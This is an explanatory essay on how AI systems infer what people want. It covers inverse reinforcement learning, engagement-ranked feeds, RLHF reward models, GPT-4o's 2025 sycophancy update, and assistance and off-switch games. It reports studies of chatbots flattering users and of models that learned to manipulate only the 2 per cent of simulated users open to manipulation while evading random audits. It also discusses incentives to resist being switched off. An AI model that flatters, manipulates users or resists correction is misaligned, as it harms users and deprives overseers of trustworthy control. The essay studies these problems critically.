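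Small errors in the observed behaviour can also be serious. If one customer slightly likes curry and another slightly dislikes it, both will order it about half the time, and a program with imperfect data may confuse them. That mistake matters little, but Skalse and Abate showed that the same kind of confusion can arise when the rewards are large.

These are worst-case results, and they don't show how often the worst case happens. A program biased toward modest numbers would choose the first row of the table and give good advice. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding some reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the true one is not among them. They also leave open whether the result about discounting holds for hyperbolic discounting, which Evans and colleagues used.

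Experimental results are more hopeful than the proofs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer review by Skalse and Abate (2024), reports that *Human irrationality* (2021) tested many behavioural models from psychology. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. However, the review also cites work showing that the results can be catastrophic when a program is wrong about which options the person was choosing between, for example because a customer never scrolled down far enough to see the pizza place.

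Biases can even help a program infer what people want, if it takes those biases into account. In an example from *Human irrationality*, two rewards of different sizes lie close to a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Similarly, a customer who is too hopeful about untried restaurants may reveal more about their tastes than one who always orders the usual curry, but only to an assistant that accounts for their optimism.

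## What happens when deployed systems learn from clicks and ratings

Skalse and Abate's proofs show how badly a program can misread people in the worst case. Social media feeds and chatbots show what happens in ordinary use, because their developers have trained them for years on users' clicks and ratings. Few of those developers meant to test a theory of the mind, but each system relies on a crude one, and researchers can compare the system's results with what users say they want.

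### Treating a click as a wish

A recommender usually ranks posts by how likely the user is to react to them. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or spending two minutes on it. Ranking by these predictions treats a reaction as a sign that the user wants to see the post, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Models of noisy rationality add random error to this assumption, so stray clicks average out, but clicks that people make on impulse and later regret do not.

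In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current video, and if the video appeals to it, the user watches another without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Each video is worth *v* to the reflective self while it is still interested, and costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each video the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*, and each video tempts the impulsive self with probability *p*. On average,

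videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each formula covers the videos the user is glad to have watched, and the second covers those they watched only because they couldn't stop. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1:

| What the platform shows | *q* | *p* | Videos per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
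| The original videos | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More tempting videos | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Videos that stay interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Even more tempting videos | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that counts only videos per visit cannot distinguish the second row from the third, though the user is much worse off in one and much better off in the other. In the last row, the reflective self expects to be worse off for opening the app, so the user stays away. A platform that kept making its videos more tempting would therefore see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

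In this model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so all the harm comes from misreading them. But the model assumes that users really want what their reflective selves want. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the viewing data neither supports nor refutes it.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to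 see more like it.

Effects are in standard deviations, relative to the newest tweets:

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

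Twitter's own experiments found that its ranking made people spend longer on the site. Yet users liked the ranked tweets only slightly more overall than those they would have seen in date order, and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets in date order.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want would therefore have made the feed more pleasant without making it fairer to those they disagree with. The test can't show what a platform could do with millions of tweets to choose from instead of twenty. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

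More recent research suggests that some reactions are much better evidence of what people want than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts that X's ranking promoted from those accounts had a slightly negative correlation with their values, at −0.15. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values much better than the posts they replied to, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If people who reply angrily then see more of what angers them, that would explain the mismatch. However,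 the data on individual reactions came from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a proper test.

### From ratings to a reward model

Chatbot developers ask for judgements more directly. They show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a *reward model*, a network that gives any answer a score *r*, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

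P(rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)])).

This is the same formula used for choice shares in gambles, with *η* set to 1. Suppose a customer asks for help to stop buying takeaway. Answer A is a plan for the week, and answer B tells the customer not to be so hard on themselves. If 73 per cent of raters prefer A, its score should be 1 higher than B's. Training adjusts the network so that its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device.

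The formula gives every answer a score on one scale, which rules out cyclic preferences. But a rater might prefer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is kinder, and C to A because it is shorter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences do contain such cycles, and that no set of scores can reproduce them.

The scoring method also treats all raters as one person. Suppose 70 per cent of raters always prefer a curry recipe with peanuts to one without, and the other 30 per cent, who are allergic, never do. The peanut recipe scores 0.85 higher, just as it would if every rater chose it seven times in ten. A chatbot trained on these scores would recommend peanuts to everyone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such training as a hidden rule for weighing some people's preferences against others'. Developers who have only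 paired comparisons can't recover the two groups, although rankings of three or more answers can help.

Finally, the formula treats raters' mistakes as random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. If many raters do so, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly, and the chatbot will learn to sound confident whether or not its answers are correct.

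Despite these flaws, the method has been very useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the technique, calls the formula an approximation that often works well. This makes sense because many of the answers a chatbot could give are plainly bad. Raters with different tastes will still mostly agree that an answer should address the question and make sense, and a crude model of people is enough to learn that. Such a model works less well when both answers are competent and one is more flattering.

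### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users when it should not have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that the update had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

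Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable numbers, and it decided to release the model. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

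Users' approval had misled OpenAI twice, first as a reward during training and then as evidence that the training had worked. A test that uses the same signal as the training is unlikely to expose a fault in that signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### How much flattery comes from ratings

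Two studies from late 2026 suggest that human ratings, which many researchers have blamed for sycophancy in general, are only part of its cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user, then counted how often raters chose the answer that agreed more and how often they chose the one that agreed less. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

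| Collection | Who chose | All claims by users | Mistaken moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public, on their own questions | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries, in a study of differing values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where people clearly favoured answers that endorsed mistaken moral claims. People may be more willing to reward flattery when it is aimed at them, though the three datasets also differ in other ways. Developers could therefore reduce the reward for flattery by changing who rates the answers and how they collect the ratings.

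*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three small open models. Developers usually train a model to imitate good answers before training it on preferences. On each of three tests, the models were already at least 92 per cent as sycophantic after the imitation stage as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This counts against the idea that ratings are the main source of sycophancy in these models. The study did not test training on feedback from live users, so it doesn't rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause of sycophancy in GPT-4o.

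### What flattering assistants do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people, on how assistants that agree too readily affect their users. In one, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

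A developer who learned only from those ratings would conclude that the sycophantic chatbot served people better. That depends on what participants wanted from the conversation. The chatbot may have given some participants the comfort they wanted, but anyone who wanted to settle the quarrel was now less likely to try.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that a flattering chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user. If the chatbot picks examples to fit what the user already believes, and the user takes them for a fair sample, the user grows more certain without getting any closer to the truth. Suppose our customer believes that takeaway costs no more than cooking, and the assistant mentions only the weeks when that was true. Every figure is accurate, but the customer ends up more certain of a false belief.

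Recent models still flatter people. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) used stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In some stories the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, and others described one conflict from both sides. Klem and Peters tested each model through its consumer app and through the API that software developers use. They checked whether it validated the writer, softened its criticism, accepted the writer's account, or told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault.

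| Model | Sycophantic responses, direct connection | Sycophantic responses, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Most studies use the direct connection, so they may underestimate what the public sees. These totals include some ordinary tact, since softening a criticism can be kind. Clearing both parties of blame is harder to defend. DeepSeek did so in 82 per cent of conflicts through the direct connection and 43 per cent in its app. None of the four models is its company's newest. Rankings also depend on the test. Gemini is among the most sycophantic models on one common measure and among the least on another.

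Sycophancy also varies with the subject of the conversation. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 25 per cent of Claude conversations about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, and described these as exceptions. Information about the user can increase sycophancy too. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. A takeaway assistant with a detailed customer profile may therefore need more safeguards against flattering the customer than an assistant without one.

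### False models, commercial goals and poor testing

A company can end up with a harmful feed or a flattering chatbot because it misunderstands its users, profits from the harm, or doesn't check for it. These causes need different remedies. A better model of people would help the well-meaning platform that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, but a platform that earns more when people can't stop watching might use the same model to keep them watching.

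The Twitter audit cannot separate the first two causes. Ranking by engagement kept people on the site, which is good for a company that sells advertising, so Twitter might have kept the ranking even if it had known how users felt about the political tweets. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o case, treating a thumbs-up as proof of a good answer helped produce the sycophancy, and the update got through because OpenAI had no test for it. The account offers little evidence about commercial motives, but a company is unlikely to volunteer any. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers in general have little incentive to remove a trait that brings users back.

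OpenAI's quick reversal shows that this particular failure could be fixed without any advance in psychology. The company did not need a theory of why people enjoy flattery to notice that the model was flattering them. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

### When the system changes what people want

In the cases so far, the user's wants stayed the same while the system misread them. But an assistant also influences what the user wants, and then learns from the result. Suppose a user would rate varied dinners 6 a night and curry every night 4, but after three nights of curry would acquire a taste for it and rate it 9.

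| Over ten nights | Total of the ratings given | Total by the customer's original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Varied dinners | 60 | 60 |
| Curry every night | 75 | 40 |

An assistant trained to maximise its total rating would serve curry every night. The two columns disagree even though every rating is true and no behavioural model has failed to predict the customer, so somebody has to decide which column counts.

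*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing people in ways they would not have wanted. A shorter time horizon can help, since an assistant optimising only for tonight's rating would serve the varied dinner. But OpenAI's remedy for GPT-4o was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could strengthen the incentive to shape what users find satisfying. The paper also compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences can change, and finds that each one either permits influence that people would object to or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

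A system can also learn to influence only the people who are easiest to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have missed the manipulation.

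There is less evidence from real users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people in the research could choose between AI styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. However, in large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, changing how the feeds were ranked had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents. Those experiments lasted at most three months and could not detect changes that a ranking system causes by altering what everybody posts.

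## Proposals for building AI without a finished science of the mind

Companies are already releasing assistants that act for people, and psychologists will not have a complete model of the mind any time soon. Researchers and developers have proposed several ways to build these assistants without one. The proposals differ most when the evidence about a person conflicts.

Suppose our customer asked a takeaway assistant to help them stop buying takeaway food. On the eleven Fridays since, they have ordered curry ten times and cooked once. Each Saturday the assistant asks how they feel about the evening before. They have regretted five of the curries, been glad of the other five, and regretted cooking. The assistant therefore has evidence for cooking from their original request, evidence for curry from their orders, and no clear evidence either way from their regrets. At eight o'clock on the twelfth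 Friday, they ask for their usual curry.

### Improving the human model

Developers could use unfinished models of people while continuing to improve them. Ho and Griffiths want a forward model to be accurate and to work in situations that nobody has studied, but researchers have tended to gain one at the expense of the other. Expected utility theory applies to any choice, but its predictions are often wrong. The biases that psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s give better predictions in particular situations, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new one.

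Machine learning can make the predictions more accurate. Ho and Griffiths use *resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory, to make them more general. Suppose a home-cooked dinner is worth 7 to the customer and a curry is worth 5, but the effort of working out what to cook reduces the value of cooking by 3 on Friday evening, when the customer is tired, and by 1 on Sunday morning. Cooking is then worth 4 on Friday, so the customer chooses curry, but it is worth 6 on Sunday, when the customer would choose to cook. The model therefore predicts that planning the menu on Sunday will change Friday's dinner from curry to a home-cooked meal, and the assistant could test this prediction.

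Assuming resource rationality might also help an AI system infer what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations of behaviour does not rule out absurd ones, such as that people always do what they least want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that assuming resource rationality may avoid this problem, because it treats people as trying to choose well within their limits. It also gives more weight to decisions people made after longer thought.

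Developers also need to know more about the people whose judgements train AI systems. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for experiments in which people take the AI's role, so that researchers can test how well human judges perform before relying on their judgements.

This work can improve an assistant's forecasts and explanations. But even a perfect model, one that showed that the customer orders curry to save effort and will regret it half the time, would not settle what the assistant should do about Friday. Giving more weight to decisions the customer thought about for longer is a normative assumption, and it may not suit this customer, who may have spent an hour on the Monday resolution only because they were brooding over a bank statement.

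### Keeping the assistant uncertain

Another approach is to build a system that treats its estimate of what people want as uncertain. An *assistance game* models the person and the AI system as two players who share a reward function that only the person knows. Because the system does well only if the person gets what they want, it has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. It gains nothing by flattering the person into giving a high rating, since its reward doesn't depend on ratings.

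*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose our assistant has the usual curry ready to order at half past seven, before the customer has said anything. It can place the order, drop it, or show it to the customer and wait. The order is worth 3 if the customer would be glad of it and −2 if they would regret it, and dropping it is worth 0. The table gives the average value of ordering at once and of asking.

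| Assistant's estimate that the customer would be glad | Order at once | Ask a customer who always answers correctly | Ask a customer who is wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 2.75 | 2.85 | 2.26 |

At 50 per cent, the assistant should ask even though the customer makes mistakes, but at 95 per cent it should ask only if the customer answers wrongly less than about 3 per cent of the time.

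Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could turn out either well or badly. A robot that is certain what the human wants has a reason to wait only if the human is perfectly rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) found that uncertainty was also necessary to give the robot a reason to wait when it inferred a fallible human's preferences from their choices.

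An AI system should not always defer to people. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, for example, should not let the toddler switch it off. Too much uncertainty also makes a system useless. An assistant that was equally unsure about every dish in the city could not sensibly recommend one.

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the computer game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. A simulated player completed 71 per cent of a house in 200 actions alone, and 80 per cent in 158 actions with the assistant's help. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built some walls too tall and the player broke one of the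 extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

This is good evidence that an assistant can work out a complicated goal by watching someone pursue it. But the player knows from the start which house to build, while our customer has not settled on a goal. Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a model of how players behave, and they stress that an assistant trained with a poor model could do badly with real people.

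Asking helps only if the customer's answer depends on whether they would be glad of the curry. If they are so tired on Fridays that they say yes every time, asking is worth 0.50, the same as ordering at once. A false human model can also stop the assistant from asking. An assistant that took past orders as proof of what the customer wants might be 95 per cent sure after ten curries in eleven weeks. It would then order without asking, and it would be wrong about half the time, judging by the Saturday answers.

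*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this kind of overconfidence by comparing a robot that obeys every order with one that infers the person's preferences from their orders and acts on those. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the inferring robot's model of the person is correct, that robot does better on average, because it learns which orders to ignore. With one standard method of inference, it doesn't matter if the robot misjudges how error-prone the person is. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys.

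Suppose the assistant compares restaurants only by price and speed. One is cheap and quick, another is expensive and slow, and a third is exactly halfway between them on both. No weighting of price and speed makes the third the single best choice. If the customer orders from it because a friend cooks there, the assistant can only conclude that the order was a mistake.

Irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than one that obeyed blindly. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also suggest that it obey a person's first few orders while checking whether its model can explain them, and keep obeying if the model can't. This is a sensible precaution against a bad model, but it doesn't help when the customer's instructions conflict.

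### Replacing preferences with the norms of a role

Assistance games still assume that the person has a reward function for the system to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and may do so differently in different situations. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to the roles they fill. They think a good assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants, lets that person's values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others.

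They argue that chatbot training already works partly like this. Raters apply a standard when they judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and they may not be choosing the answer they would want for themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. Choosing between two curries is a similar task, but deciding whether to keep a resolution may not be, because people may have no common scale for comparing the options.

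Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, defends the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that some options cannot be ranked on a single scale. Suppose someone has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. If a utility function *u* represents their taste, then *u*(pie) = *u*(sorbet). They like pie better with whipped cream, so *u*(pie with cream) must be greater than *u*(sorbet). But they may still find pie with cream no tastier than sorbet. If so, the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty, even though neither was tastier. Chang calls such options *on a par*.

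Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not settle these choices for people. On Chang's account, a person can settle one by committing to an option, and the commitment itself gives them a reason to choose it. The Monday resolution may have been such a commitment. If so, an assistant that treated it as just more evidence of how much the customer likes curry would misunderstand it.

The dessert argument depends on the taster knowing exactly how much they like each dessert. Someone whose preferences do fit on a single scale, but who knows only roughly where each dessert falls on it, might easily tell that cream improves the pie and still be unable to compare the improved pie with something as different as sorbet. Goodman, following Chang, replies that people have authority over their own tastes, but the experiments with swapped photographs give some reason to doubt this. The difference matters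 to an assistant because more information could help a customer who is merely unsure, but not one whose options are on a par.

A program does not have to rank every pair of options. Benavoli and colleagues describe rules that return both options when the difference is too small to notice, or when each is better by a different measure. An assistant using such a rule could tell a customer that it sees no clear winner.

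Role-based norms are hard to specify in detail. To respect the customer's values, an assistant has to know whether the value at stake is thrift, comfort or keeping promises to oneself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to agree on what makes a good general-purpose assistant, and that the assistant will still have to learn each user's preferences.

A system rewarded for success across many kinds of request could also have an incentive to steer users towards easy ones, such as ordering a curry, and away from hard ones, such as changing a habit. To prevent this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system no preference over which kind of request it receives, but they say it is still unclear how to do this at scale.

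### Stating values in words

Anthropic and OpenAI set out values for their models in ordinary language and rely on the models to understand it. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, had earlier called for social scientists to work on AI safety.

Anthropic acknowledges that strict rules are more predictable than judgement and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, and training a model on a narrow rule can change it more broadly. If Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that did not serve the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. Anthropic therefore mostly explains its reasons and leaves Claude to apply them. It wants Claude to care about users' "deep interests and intentions", beyond pleasing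 them or following instructions naively.

OpenAI gives a similar reason for the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company's models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. One of the Spec's values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

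Anthropic and OpenAI both assume that a model can learn from human writing what people mean by words such as "intention" and "wellbeing", and can apply those words to cases that nobody has described. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI, which uses a chain of command to determine which instruction applies when two conflict.

The best argument for this approach is that a language model can pick up many of the unwritten assumptions people use to interpret one another, as GPT-4o seems to have done with the choices between sweets. A written document also lets outsiders see a company's aims and object to them.

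But a model may understand a word and still apply it badly. In tests with stories like the one about mouldy crisps, models often identified what a character believed but then failed to use that information. Training on ratings can also push a model towards flattery, whatever its written values are. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Model Spec's new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Our customer's case is difficult because the considerations conflict. Anthropic accepts that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate than rule-following, and expects parts of its document to look wrong in retrospect.

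### Modelling people as little as possible

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questioned whether developers should want AI systems to understand people well. They were concerned mainly with future systems of very general ability, and they called for more research on systems that can do useful work without a model of humans.

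Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system can model what people approve of. Suppose a system designs a transport network for a new city, and the experts who review the plan like it. Their approval is good evidence that the plan is sound if the system has no model of what experts find convincing, but a system with a detailed model may have found a plan that looks good to them and would work badly. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a mark shows what a student knows if they studied the subject but means less if they studied only past papers. OpenAI had a related problem with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, when it used people's approval both to train the model and to evaluate it.

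They also worry about bugs. Accidentally reversing the sign of a system's objective is likely to have much worse results if the objective was human wellbeing than if it was solving puzzles. A good psychological model also makes it easier for a faulty system to deceive or manipulate people. If a system accurately represents the things people value and cares about them, outsiders could threaten those things to control the system. More speculatively, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

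Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge the drawbacks of building AI that doesn't model people. People want AI systems to carry out vague requests, which are hard to turn into precise tasks without a model of what the person meant. Even abstract tasks can carry information about people, because a puzzle reveals something about whoever designed it. Imitating human thinking may also be the best way to make a system capable.

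The proposal suits some jobs much better than others. A program that plans a delivery rider's route needs a map and traffic data but hardly any psychology. It is harder to avoid psychology in an assistant that has to respond to "Help me stop buying takeaway". Today's chatbots have learned about people from huge amounts of human writing, so their developers cannot simply leave out a model of people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop such a model, but it would not have learned what it means to resolve to change a habit.

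### What each approach would do on Friday

Each of these proposals allows more than one response to the customer's request at eight o'clock. The table lists a plausible response for each proposal, the obstacle the proposal removes, and the one that remains.

| Approach | Response to "the usual" | Obstacle removed | Obstacle that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better human model | Offers a ten-minute meal, because effort seems to be the cause | Poor forecasts and wrong explanations, if the model is good | Deciding which of the customer's wishes counts |
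| Uncertain assistant | Asks whether they still want it, then follows the answer | The assistant's reason to resist correction | Knowing how far to trust a Friday answer |
| Norms of a role | Mentions the resolution and the mixed regrets, then leaves the choice to them | The need to rank every option on one scale | Agreeing on the norms and applying them |
| Values in words | Weighs the request against the resolution, and probably checks before ordering | The need to define values mathematically | Making sure the model applies the words well |
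| Little human modelling | Enforces a 20-minute delay that the customer set up in advance | Much of the risk that the assistant misreads or manipulates them | The customer has to understand their own habits |

Developers can combine several of these proposals. An assistant could predict that Fridays are difficult, ask the customer on Sunday whether they want a delay on Friday orders, and then apply the delay without trying to read their mood. If the prediction was wrong, the customer would lose 20 minutes. An assistant that wrongly concluded the customer needed protecting from curry might refuse the order altogether.

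Three of the responses in the table follow what the customer says on Friday evening, so they will usually end in curry. The customer might well answer differently on Sunday. The developer could try asking on each day and compare how often the customer has regrets, but ten more Fridays would be too few to show which is better. Even if the true chance of regret stayed at one half, the number of regrets would fall from five to three or fewer about one time in six. The comparison would also identify the right day only if the customer's regrets are a better guide to what they want than their words or habits.
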